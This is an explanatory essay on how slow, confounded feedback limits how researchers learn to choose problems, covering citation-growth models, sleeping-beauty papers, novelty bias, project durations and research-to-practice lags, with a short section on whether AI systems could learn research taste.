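# Feedback delay and credit assignment in research careers

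## What counts as feedback on a research choice

Research taste is the ability to judge which research questions, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing. A scientist uses it to pick a project, to drop a line of work that is no longer productive, and to decide which of two experiments to run first. Researchers commonly believe that taste comes with experience, but the feedback from that experience is slow and hard to interpret. A chess player knows by the end of the game whether a plan worked, while a scientist may wait years to find out whether a research problem was a good pick. By then the result also reflects her colleagues, her equipment, her luck and what the rest of the field was doing.

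*Feedback delay* is the time between making a choice and seeing its outcome. *Credit assignment*, a term from machine learning, means working out which of many earlier decisions and circumstances produced that outcome. Long delays and the difficulty of assigning credit limit how much a person can learn in one career about choosing research. Both problems also come up in debate about artificial intelligence, because an AI system could in principle learn from far more research outcomes than any scientist lives to see.

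### What taste covers

Writers define research taste differently. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah (2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he contrasts taste with technique, the skill of carrying the work out. In *TasteVal*, a test of research judgement in AI systems, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use the term more broadly, to include picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The AI company Anthropic adds knowing when an approach is a dead end, in *When AI builds itself* (2026). *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term scientific impact.

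These differences matter because each definition of taste implies a different test. A week in the laboratory can show whether someone designs informative experiments, but nothing in the first year can settle whether they spot ideas with long-term impact. The broad definition covers both abilities, so for any particular judgement one has to ask when its outcome arrives and what kind of outcome it is.

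### One project, from the choice to the verdict

Ines, an invented researcher, works on sodium-ion batteries and has time for one new project. She could test an additive that might stop the cells from losing capacity as they age, or study why a certain electrode material cracks. She picks the additive.

Ines's first feedback is the result of an experiment, which takes hours to weeks depending on the field. She waits three weeks because she has to charge and discharge her test cells a few hundred times. The cells with the additive hold up better, so she learns that she set up the experiment sensibly and that the idea may be right. She doesn't learn whether anyone needed the additive, because the result would look the same either way.

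Finishing a project takes months to years, and hers took eighteen months. She now knows how the additive works, at what dose, and in which cells it fails. She also knows how much work the answer took, which she did not learn from the first curve. This helps her judge her choice, because an interesting question can still be a poor pick if it is too hard to answer with the tools at hand.

Then Ines submits a paper, and after some months two or three reviewers tell her whether they find it sound and whether they find it interesting. These are the first opinions she gets from people who did not choose the project. The reviewers have more results to go on than she had at the start, but nobody has used the work yet, so they are still guessing about the paper's future, much as she was.

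After a paper is published, other researchers may cite it. Citing a paper takes little effort, and many citations are perfunctory, but each one records another researcher's decision that the paper had some bearing on their own work. This is why *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* treats citations as the scientific community's feedback on an idea. A paper's citations can take years to show its importance.

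The last form of feedback is use, which comes anywhere from a few years to several decades later. A manufacturer puts the additive into its cells, or a group in another field borrows the mechanism, or neither happens. People who build on the work risk money or years of their careers, so their decision is much harder to dismiss than a citation.

Each of these signals shows more directly than the one before it whether the question was worth asking. The early ones arise inside the project, where everybody has already accepted the question, while the later ones depend on outsiders who have their own needs and can ignore it. Early signals can therefore be discouraging even when later ones are good. Suppose the additive had failed. Ines would have had a bad three weeks, a discouraging eighteen months and a thin paper. Yet her measurements might have shown that the capacity loss starts somewhere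 nobody had looked, and other groups might have spent the next decade working there. That use would have made the project the best choice of her career, even though the additive failed.

*Outcome* here loosely means whatever a research choice led to, whether a result, a paper or later use by others. When someone says that a researcher "learned from the outcome", it is fair to ask which outcome they mean.

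Late signals are also harder to interpret. By the time a manufacturer adopts the additive, the price of lithium may have risen and made sodium cells attractive, a student may have found the right dose by accident, or a rival group with a better additive may have lost its funding. The adoption is good evidence that the question was worth asking, but it is hard to tell how much of it Ines should credit to her judgement on the day she chose. This credit assignment problem tends to get worse as the signal gets better, because better signals take longer to arrive and each extra year gives unrelated causes more time to affect the outcome.

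### Lags and loops

The *verdict lag* is the time between finishing a project and knowing, well enough to learn from it, whether it was worth doing. The feedback delay is the verdict lag plus the length of the project. If Ines spends a year and a half on a project and needs five years of citations to judge it, her verdict lag is five years and her feedback delay is six and a half. If the reviewers' opinion is enough for her, the lag is only a few months, and if she waits for industrial use, it may be more than a decade. The lag depends partly on the project and partly on how much evidence she demands. A researcher can shorten it by accepting a signal that is less relevant to what she wants to know.

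A *learning loop* consists of one choice, its outcome, and the change in judgement that follows. It is complete only when the outcome is known, so it is easy to count more loops than have been completed. At eighteen months per project, Ines will have chosen and started four more projects before the verdict on the first one arrives after six and a half years. She may well have chosen better each time, because she could learn from experiments, finished projects and reviews, but she could not yet learn from how the additive eventually fared.

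She also doesn't learn how the other candidate would have turned out, unless someone else studies the cracking electrode and publishes. Olah estimates that a researcher who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one tried. Nearly all of a scientist's judgements about ideas are therefore decisions not to pursue them, and most of those decisions never produce a result that could show whether they were right.

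### What researchers report

Olah sees slow feedback as the central obstacle to acquiring research taste. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. He gives the same reason in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he says the loop is slow because "you have to go and do the entire project". His suggestions for speeding it up mostly replace the real outcome with a quicker and noisier opinion.

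Olah published this as a rough note, and it rests on his experience as a researcher and mentor rather than on a count. Still, someone who needs three months to test an idea properly can test only about four a year. If anything, the estimate is optimistic. Machine learning is a fast field because its experiments run on computers and don't depend on cells aging or mice growing. Olah also mostly means feedback from the finished project, which shows whether the idea worked when someone carried it out. It takes longer to learn whether anyone else cares about the result.

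Researchers often find out within minutes or days whether they designed an experiment, hunted for a bug or interpreted a plot well, but they wait months or years to learn whether they chose a good problem or committed a group to a good direction. These two kinds of judgement probably improve at different speeds, so an experienced researcher may have excellent instincts about experiments but still have undeveloped instincts about problems.

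A new researcher's intuition is like an untrained neural network, which starts with more or less random settings and becomes useful only after training on many varied examples. The examples a researcher needs are research choices together with their outcomes. Researchers get these quickly for experiment design but only a few times a year for the choice of problems, and a network that received training data at that rate would barely improve. The comparison is imperfect, since people can reason in depth about a single failure and a network in training mostly cannot. Still, novices lack data, and more talent or effort would only partly make up for that.

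TasteVal is a deliberately built example of quick feedback. The AI model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model designs the next one, until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end processor or 120 hours have passed. Scoring an attempt typically takes under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the research problems in advance, and they list picking problems worth solving among the significant parts of taste that they do not measure. This omission is understandable, because a benchmark that graded the choice of problem by its eventual results might take a decade to produce a score.

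Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that extra computing time and extra processors help a researcher in different ways. With more time, she can study one set of results before she designs the next set, but with more processors she can only make each set larger. The same applies to people. If Ines hired five students to run five projects side by side, she would see more outcomes, but they would all arrive at about the same time, too late for the result of one project to inform her choice of another.

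The way careers progress makes this worse. Anthropic describes the progression among its own employees: newcomers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced people receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. On that pattern, a researcher is well into her career before she starts making the choices with the longest feedback delay. The lessons can also become outdated. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the role of experiment in research, compares taste to capital that depreciates as the frontier of a field moves on, very quickly in fields such as AI. Feedback that arrives after ten years may therefore concern a choice made when the field was very different.

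### The argument about AI

If taste is scarce because outcomes are scarce, then a learner with access to more outcomes ought to acquire more of it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Research taste improves mainly by seeing how research choices turned out.
2. A person sees few such outcomes, and sees them late and tangled up with other causes.
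3. People can give an AI learner far more outcomes than any human researcher gets.
4. An AI learner can therefore come to judge research better than human researchers do.

Writers usually support the opening premise with a remark about experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) calls forecasting an idea's chance of success a skill that even expert researchers acquire only through substantial experience. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, describes an intern at a leading AI laboratory who kept proposing experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because he could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner attributes this ability to the senior researcher's years of running all sorts of experiments. The word "mainly" in the premise is important because researchers also learn from teachers,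 reading and reasoning, and the argument requires outcomes to matter more than these.

Olah's account and the story of Ines are about how few outcomes a human career produces. This is also the easiest part to check, because one can measure how long projects last, how long citations take to accumulate and how many projects a scientist completes.

Aschenbrenner gives an early and full statement of the claim that AI learners can have more outcomes to learn from than human researchers. He expects automated researchers to read every machine-learning paper, think deeply about every experiment their laboratory has ever run, and learn in parallel from each of their copies, until they have accumulated "the equivalent of millennia of experience". He adds that developers could easily train them to predict the results of millions of experiments. This picture includes two kinds of outcomes. Some are already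 recorded in papers, logs and citation counts, and a machine can take them in as fast as its hardware allows. Others will not exist until someone runs the experiment or the field responds. *You can't skip exploration* emphasizes the second kind. It grants that AI systems could come to observe far more than the longest-lived human expert, but insists that even the best reasoner in the world, with everybody's general knowledge combined, would still have to experiment to discover anything new.

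More outcomes improve a learner's judgement only if they bear on the kind of choice in question and the learner extracts enough from each one. For choosing problems, a million results from small experiments would have to teach the learner something about which problems matter, or the learner would also need many outcomes of problem choices. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI systems could easily reach superhuman intuitions about machine-learning experiments. Anthropic is more guarded. It counts research taste as a human advantage "for now" and says it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce the judgement needed to choose problems. But it also suggests that taste may turn out to be like explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, which AI systems did badly at first and later learned to do well.

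## How long citations take to show a paper's importance

Citations are a crude measure of whether a research choice was good, but each one has a date, so they are a convenient way to measure how long feedback takes. A few years of citations are enough to judge most papers. Papers that turn out to matter a great deal often take longer to stand out, and a few are hardly cited for decades before other researchers take an interest in them.

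### How an ordinary paper collects citations

A typical paper's yearly citations rise for a few years and then decline. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) explains this pattern with three mechanisms. Papers that already have many citations attract more because they are more visible, which network scientists call *preferential attachment*. Papers also age, as later work absorbs what was new in them. And some papers are more attractive to cite than others of the same age and citation count, which the model represents with a number called *fitness*. Wang and colleagues inferred fitness from the community's response to a paper rather than judging its novelty or importance themselves, so the model can't identify a good paper that everybody ignored.

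Multiplying the three together gives the relative chance that a paper receives its next citation at a given moment. From this they derived a formula for the number of citations, c, that a paper has collected by time t after publication:

c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ) / σ

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, μ sets how soon its citations arrive, and σ sets how widely they are spread out. The constant m is the average number of references in a new paper, which Wang and colleagues set to 30 throughout. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It represents the paper's ageing, and is near 0 when the paper comes out and close to 1 when the paper is old. The exponential comes from preferential attachment, in which citations bring in more citations, so the total grows like savings at compound interest.

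Once a paper has aged completely, Φ equals 1 and the formula reduces to m(e^λ − 1), the paper's total citations or *ultimate impact*. This total depends on fitness alone, so a slow paper and a fast paper of equal fitness end up with the same number of citations. The *impact time* measures a paper's speed and is roughly exp(μ), the time at which Φ reaches 1/2. To check the formula, Wang and colleagues rescaled the citation histories of 7,775 Physical Review papers using each paper's own three parameters, and found that they all fell onto a single curve.

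### One physics paper, year by year

For one Physical Review paper, Wang and colleagues obtained λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. These values make sense only if time is measured in days, because exp(7.38) is about 1,604, and 1,604 days is 4.4 years, while 1,604 months is 134 years. The values give an ultimate impact of 30 × (e^2.87 − 1), or about 499 citations.

After two years, t is 730 days, so x is −0.66 and Φ is about 0.256. Multiplying Φ by 2.87 gives 0.735, e to that power is about 2.09, and 30 × (2.09 − 1) is about 33 citations. The table repeats this calculation for later years. The last column shows a minor paper that ages at the same speed but has a fitness of only 0.25, so it eventually gets eight or nine citations.

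| Years after publication | Citations of the fitted paper | Share of its final 499 | Share of the minor paper's final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 7% | 23% |
| 5 | 113 | 23% | 51% |
| 10 | 231 | 46% | 73% |
| 20 | 363 | 73% | 88% |

The fitted paper takes eleven years to collect half of its citations, while the minor paper takes less than five. Both age at the same speed, so the whole difference comes from compounding. The fitted paper's early citations keep attracting more, and most of that growth happens late. This also makes the impact time a poor guide to how long highly cited papers take to collect their citations. At 4.4 years, halfway through its aging, the fitted paper has 96 citations, less than a fifth of its total.

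A researcher can learn something from a partial count. If Ines's additive paper had 33 citations after two years, she would know that it hadn't failed, but not how good it was. A paper with λ = 1.13, μ = 6.2 and σ = 1 also has 33 citations after two years, but it ends with 63. After five years the two papers have 113 and 53 citations, which makes them easy to tell apart. For pairs like this, the five-year verdict lag assumed earlier for Ines is about right.

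Real papers behave similarly. Wang and colleagues took papers published in 1990 in *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, three journals of very different prominence, and selected those with five to nine citations after two years. Their citation counts diverged over the next two decades. The team then selected papers with a fitness of about 1. The *Cell* papers had more citations at first, but the counts had largely converged by year 20. So an early count partly reflects the journal a paper appeared in, and the advantage of a prominent journal fades slowly.

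Short-term citation counts can even move in the opposite direction from long-term impact. A journal's *impact factor* is the average number of citations its papers receive in their first two years or so. Between 1998 and 2006, the impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30. According to the model, the ultimate impact of a typical *Cell* paper rose over roughly the same period, from 366 citations to 573. But the impact time also grew, from 2.4 years to 4, so fewer of the citations arrived in time to count towards the impact factor.

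### Do early citations predict later ones?

To test whether the model could predict new citations as well as fit past ones, Wang and colleagues fitted it to the early years of each paper and forecast the rest. They used 4,492 Physical Review papers from the 1960s that had at least ten citations after five years. For each paper, the model gave a most likely citation count at year 30 and a range around it, and the actual count fell within that range for 93.5% of the papers. (The main text reports this figure for forecasts from five years of data, but a caption reports it for forecasts from ten.) Three older growth models did far worse, underestimating citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

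The 93.5% shows that the model's estimate of its uncertainty is about right, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the model predicts each paper's citations closely. The range extends two standard deviations from the most likely count, and if the uncertainty is estimated correctly, such a range should contain about 95% of cases, however wide it is.

Jian Wang (not the Dashun Wang who helped to build the model), Mei and Hicks challenged the model in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). When they repeated the analysis, 14.75% of papers got absurdly large values of λ and μ, with correspondingly large errors. They concluded that a paper's short-term citations are a better estimate of its long-term citations than the model's prediction. The modellers replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that these errors come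 from overfitting, which standard techniques prevent, and that their model beats the simple estimate even without those techniques.

In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) tracked fifty years of citations to 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968. They sorted the papers into four classes by the share of their fifty-year citation total received by each year, regardless of the total's size. In the fastest class (1,686 papers), more than half of the citations came within two years, compared with only 7% in the slowest class (374 papers).

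Papers in the slowest class became the most cited. After fifty years, each had about a 60% chance of being in the top tenth of the whole sample. At two years, though, they had about as many citations as papers in the other classes, so nobody could have identified them from their citation counts.

Reia and Fontanari then used several models to predict citation counts at year 50 from the first ten years of data. For the fastest class, the best forecast was that the papers would receive no more citations. The model of Wang and colleagues was the most accurate for the other three classes, but its predictions for the slowest class were still off by about 40% on average. Citations to those papers typically pick up again around twenty years after publication, and this can't be predicted from the first ten years.

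Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluating researchers, because evaluations usually look at about the first five years. I think their data support a milder conclusion. By year ten the slowest class already had the highest median count, so its papers had begun to stand out, even though nobody could tell how many citations they would eventually receive. About 224 of the slowest class's 374 papers (60%) reached the most cited tenth, where they made up a little under half of the papers. The rest came from faster classes.

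Both tests also left out the hardest cases, because they included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years. Only about a fifth of the papers in the journals Reia and Fontanari studied had that many. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for work such as Erdős and Rényi's on random graphs, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged.

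### Papers that sleep for decades

*Delayed recognition* means that a paper collects few citations for years and many later. The bibliometrician van Raan named the extreme cases *sleeping beauties* in 2004. Earlier searches for them used thresholds, such as a minimum number of years with few citations, and the number found depended on the thresholds. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) proposed a score that needs no thresholds, called the *beauty coefficient*, or B.

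To compute it, plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from the count in the publication year to the count in the peak year. The line shows how the paper would have reached its peak by steady growth. For every year up to the peak, take the distance by which the actual count falls short of the line and divide it by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is zero. B is the sum of the results. Take an invented paper that receives 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and then 10 citations a year:

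| Year | Citations | Line | Shortfall | Shortfall ÷ citations (or ÷ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 13. If the paper's citations had grown steadily, as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, B would be zero. A paper whose citations stay above the line gets a negative score. Ke and colleagues also define an *awakening year*, when the citation curve lies furthest from the line. For the invented paper, that is year 4, just before the jump.

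For a paper that nobody cites until its peak year, the sum simplifies to B = c(T − 1)/2, where c is the number of citations in the peak year and T is the paper's age in that year. A paper that peaks at age ten scores 45 with ten citations that year and 450 with a hundred. A paper that peaks at age fifty with a hundred citations scores 2,450. The score therefore increases with both the time a paper goes uncited and the number of citations in its peak year. Citations after the peak year don't affect it.

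A 1906 paper by Freundlich on adsorption in solutions has the highest score for delayed recognition among 22 million papers, at 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data with many variables, also began to be cited much more in 2002, 66 years after his death. Fame evidently doesn't prevent a long delay, since the top fifteen includes the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, whose citations began to rise sharply in 1994.

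Papers that go unnoticed for years are often picked up by researchers in another field. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline. In 1977 an anthropology journal published Zachary's study of how conflict splits small groups. It went almost unnoticed for some thirty years, until network scientists began testing their algorithms on the social network it described.

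### How rare delayed recognition is

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, came to think that people made too much of stories of delayed recognition. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) searched the 450,000 research and review articles in the index's 1980 edition for those with few citations in the first five years but at least 50, or ten times the journal's 20-year impact factor, in the next fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

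Ke and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view, describing sleeping beauties as far from exceptional. They found that beauty coefficients range continuously over several orders of magnitude, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties.

Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Glänzel and Garfield followed each article for twenty years, which would have missed all of Ke and colleagues' top fifteen papers, since each took at least 46 years to awaken. The two studies also differ in how big an awakening has to be. A beauty coefficient of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, and a paper that nobody cites until it receives eight citations in its tenth year scores 36. Glänzel and Garfield would hardly have counted that as an awakening. The continuum therefore includes many small, late rises in citations along with the famous cases.

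How common sleeping beauties are depends on where one sets the cutoff, because beauty scores form a continuum. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, point to the top 0.1% of scores as clear cases of delayed recognition and note that this is about ten times Glänzel and Garfield's share. But their choice of cutoff fixes that share, so it can't show how common delayed recognition is. Better evidence that the phenomenon is real comes from a simulation by Ke and colleagues, who randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers without letting any paper cite a later one. The highest beauty coefficient in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas real physics papers reach well over a thousand, which suggests that chance and the growth of the literature don't produce such long delays.

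Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the definition. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, applied two definitions to Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition. Garfield's test requires at most ten citations in the first ten years and a tenfold increase by year twenty. His article fails because it had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield himself. Van Raan's test ignores self-citations. Without them, the article received ten citations in 25 years and then, from 2007, twenty in four years. That makes it a "sleeping beauty", a paper recognized late, but it would just miss van Raan's later requirement of more than five citations a year after awakening.

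Glänzel and Garfield's figure is probably the more useful one for a scientist trying to learn from her own record. At their rate, a scientist who writes a hundred papers has little more than a 1% chance of producing a sleeping beauty that wakes within twenty years. But Ke and colleagues' continuum suggests that milder delays, which might make her misjudge a decent paper, are much more common.

### The extra wait for novel work

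Delay affects unusual research more, which makes it more harmful than if it were random. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied all of the more than one million research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. They called papers *highly novel* if their novelty score was in the top 1% of their field, and the other novel papers *moderately novel*.

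Wang, Veugelers and Stephan compared novel and non-novel papers' chances of becoming a *big hit*, one of the 1% most cited papers of its field and year. They repeated the analysis with citations from the first year, the first two years and so on up to fourteen. They report in a summary for the economics site VoxEU that highly novel papers were less likely than non-novel ones to be big hits in counts of less than three years. From the fourth year on, highly novel papers were more likely to be big hits, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers were less likely to be big hits in any count shorter than five years, and they pulled clearly ahead only after at least nine.

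The less novel papers wait longer, perhaps partly because a smaller advantage takes longer to become statistically significant. But moderately novel papers also stay behind for longer at the start, which suggests that some of the delay is real. The two groups together make up a ninth of all papers, so the nine-year wait is much more common than sleeping beauties are.

After fourteen years, the odds of a big hit were 40% higher for highly novel papers than for comparable conventional ones. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about 1.4%, so nearly all novel papers still don't become big hits. Even after fourteen years, one novel paper without a big success is therefore very weak evidence about whether the choice to pursue it was sensible.

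Novel papers became highly cited only in fields other than their own. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, 18% lower for the highly novel papers. The sources best placed to give a researcher early feedback, her close colleagues and the leading journals in her field, are therefore the least likely to show her that a novel project was a good idea.

Lin and colleagues measured a different kind of outcome, which takes longer still. A paper's *disruption score* rests on what later papers cite along with it. If they cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, it seems to have replaced what came before. If they cite it together with those works, it seems to have developed them. The score is

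D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where n₁ counts later papers of the replacing kind, n₂ those that cite both, and n₃ those that cite only the older works. It runs from −1, for pure development, to 1, for pure disruption.

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had a disruption score of 0.2 in its first year, nearly 0.8 after ten years, and 0.96 in 2018. David Baltimore's 1970 paper, which showed that genetic information can also pass from RNA to DNA, reached −0.45 within five years and then hardly changed. Among 87,475 papers from 1970, scores likewise settled within about five years for papers that developed earlier work, but generally took ten years or more for disruptive papers. Of the papers with unusual combinations of references, 61% ended up disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional papers.

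Some of this slowness comes from the measure itself. Researchers who cite a recent paper tend to cite its sources too, but twenty years later they often cite the paper alone, so scores may rise simply because researchers stop citing older work. A high score also doesn't guarantee importance. Deng, Gu and colleagues note in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* that highly disruptive papers aren't necessarily milestones and may receive very few citations. The ten-year figure is best read as the time it takes to see what role a paper played.

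Ten years is a long time for a young scientist. By 2006, only 15% of people with US doctorates in the biological sciences had a tenure-track position six years after the degree, down from 55% in 1973 (Wang and Barabási, *The Science of Science*, 2021). Many people who chose a daring thesis topic are probably no longer choosing topics for an academic group by the time the thesis's disruption score settles.

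### Whether the most instructive outcomes arrive last

A researcher learns something from an outcome when it differs from what she expected. If her paper looks promising after two years and does well over twenty, she learns little from the later citation count. Papers whose early signs were wrong could do more to correct her judgement, but she can only recognize them late.

Failure is usually apparent sooner than success. Glänzel and Garfield found that a paper without citations in its first three to five years will probably never have many, even in slow fields such as mathematics. Ines could dismiss an uncited paper after five years and seldom be wrong. Telling a good paper from an outstanding one takes ten years or more. If she judged all her projects at five years, she would have a reasonable sense of what fails, but she would be biased against moderately novel projects, whose advantage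 would not yet have appeared. Anyone who uses two-year citations as a substitute for the final outcome has the same bias.

I doubt, however, that she would learn much from the very latest outcomes, even if she lived to see them. Zachary's study became famous because it contained a convenient network, and the algorithms that made the network useful did not exist when he chose his topic. We can therefore learn hardly anything from its success about whether conflict in small groups was a good question to pick in the 1970s. Similarly, Wang and colleagues mention that older papers on superconductivity gained a burst of citations in the 1980s because other researchers had discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures.

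Citation counts are probably most useful for judging a research choice around five to fifteen years after publication. By then the early advantage from the journal has begun to fade and most novel work has had time to be noticed, but the situation in which the researcher made her choice is still recognizable. This range is a judgement based on the patterns above, since none of these studies measured what scientists learned from their citations.

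### What citations fail to measure

Even a final citation count is an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate record of a paper's worth. When Mir and Ausloos looked up Garfield's 1980 article, Scopus listed 45 citations, the Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205. After removing errors and duplicates and adding self-citations that the databases had missed, they arrived at 234. The article is an unusual case because it appeared in a magazine that Garfield owned, but the fivefold difference between the lowest count and the corrected one shows how much a count can depend on which journals a database covers.

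Citation counts from different periods also mean different things. According to Wang and Barabási, the scientific literature has doubled about every twelve years for more than a century, so about four times as many new papers could cite a 24-year-old paper now as when it was published. Those new papers also compete with each other for attention. Fields differ in how many references a paper usually has, so a hundred citations in mathematics is not the same achievement as a hundred in cell biology.

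Researchers may also use an idea long before they cite its source. Statisticians worked with principal component analysis for decades before 2002, and physicists argued about the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper long before 1994. In both cases the date of the awakening probably reflects who was writing papers, and whom they thought of crediting, as much as when the idea became important. Citation counts can also overstate a paper's importance, because they give perfunctory and critical citations the same weight as any other. An AI model that learns research taste from citation counts learns the same errors.

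Citations don't show what would have happened without the paper, which is perhaps their most serious omission for judging a choice of problem. Wang and Barabási argue that if one scientist misses a discovery, someone else will usually make it. Baltimore's RNA paper appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as a paper by Howard Temin's group on the same topic. If Baltimore had picked another problem in 1970, biology would have lost very little time. A paper is cited for its discovery whether others would have made it a week later or thirty years later. A researcher who learns from citations alone will therefore be drawn to problems that many others are about to solve.

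Finally, citations mostly record what happens inside the literature. An abandoned project that never led to a paper has no citation count, although its failure may have been informative. If a battery manufacturer puts Ines's additive into a million cells, that use may add no citations, because the manufacturer doesn't have to publish a paper about it.

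## Project length and the lag to practical use

Citation counts start only when a paper comes out and can miss practical use altogether, so they leave out the time Ines waits during the project and the time between the finding and its first serious use.

### How long projects last

Few researchers record when they start or stop working on a question, so grant length has to serve as a rough measure of project length. The average research grant from the US National Science Foundation lasts 3.1 years, according to NSF (2023). European Research Council (ERC) grants are longer. Consolidator and Advanced Grants last five years, and Synergy Grants, for groups of two to four lead researchers, last six, according to the University of Coimbra's *ERC in a nutshell*. The new ERC Plus Grants last four to seven years. Researchers can lead only one in their lifetime, according to the call text on the website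 EU Funding Assistance, so they cannot apply what they learn from it to a second ERC Plus Grant.

Ines could finish two eighteen-month projects on an average NSF grant, while a field ecologist may need several grants to finish a single project.

Doctorates are easier to time, because universities record when students start and finish. In the United States, the median doctorate of 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, according to *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics center for science. The median was 5.7 years in biology and 5.6 in computer science, even though experiments are faster in computer science. Computer science students presumably use the speed to do more or bigger projects rather than to graduate sooner.

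The length of a single experiment varies widely between fields. A machine-learning researcher can often train a small model overnight, and Olah estimates that properly testing an idea takes about three months. An ecologist who studies a meadow gets one growing season a year. At Rothamsted in England, researchers have been fertilizing strips of a hay meadow and recording what grows there since 1856, so the people who started the experiment died before most of its results came in.

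Among US trials of AIDS treatments that ran between 1986 and 1996, the median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. In physics, researchers may have to build the instrument before they can take data. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012.

Slow experiments also make it harder to correct mistakes within a project. A machine-learning researcher who picks a bad setting on Monday can usually fix it by Wednesday, but an ecologist who makes her plots too small may find out in September and have to wait until spring to try again.

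### From the last measurement to the published paper

Conservation and applied ecology journals are also slow. Dolgin's *Research remand* describes a 2002 comparison in which they took several months longer from submission to publication than journals in three other branches of biology. Ryan O'Donnell, then a doctoral student at Utah State University, suspected that this was only part of the delay, because researchers may also take a long time to submit a paper after they finish the work.

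The AIDS trials support his claim, at least for medicine. The median time from completing a trial to first submitting a paper was 1.4 years, compared with 0.8 years from submission to publication, so the investigators accounted for more of the delay than the journals did.

Trials with positive results are typically published four to five years after approval or the start of the trial, and those with null or negative results after six to eight. The investigators know much earlier that their treatment didn't work, but a researcher elsewhere who is considering a similar treatment may commit to it during those extra years because she has seen only the successes.

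### From a finding to a treatment

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The figure comes from several different measurements. One adds up the stages from original research to routine use, which different researchers had timed separately. Another traces advances in newborn care back through four generations of cited papers, which spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, a treatment for immature lungs, and 21 years for intravenous feeding. In the drug industry, 17 years is the upper end of a range for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. These measurements may agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories often don't go back far enough to reveal much longer lags.

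A comparison from Hong Kong covers more fields, using case studies of research that had an effect outside the university. It measures the lag until that effect was strong enough to earn one of the top two grades. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* reports a lag of about 12 years in clinical medicine and 19 in dentistry, with an average of 14 across the health fields. In some other fields, the lag was only seven years.

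Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008), in a study in *Science*, used a different endpoint, the first highly cited claim that a treatment was effective. They found 32 treatments for which such a claim had appeared between 1990 and 2004 in an article with at least a thousand citations. For each treatment, they counted the years from the earliest article or patent on preparing, isolating or synthesizing it to the first highly cited claim. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. The cancer surgeon David Gorski discusses the study in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

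The 24-year median lag doesn't measure how long a researcher waits to see her idea succeed. For vitamin E, the lag begins when chemists first described it, and they weren't trying to treat heart disease. It ends with a claim that the treatment works, which can be wrong. Later research wholly or partly contradicted some of the 32 claims, including the one for vitamin E, and those had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. The overall median is therefore high partly because it includes exaggerated claims about old substances that somebody tried on a new disease.

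The lag also depends on the starting point. The median rose from 24 years to 27 when the team counted from the first description of any similar agent. The citation threshold also limits which treatments can enter the sample. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, objects that a thousand citations are easier to reach for a common or prominent disease. Bone marrow transplants and the important antibody treatments for cancer were not in the sample.

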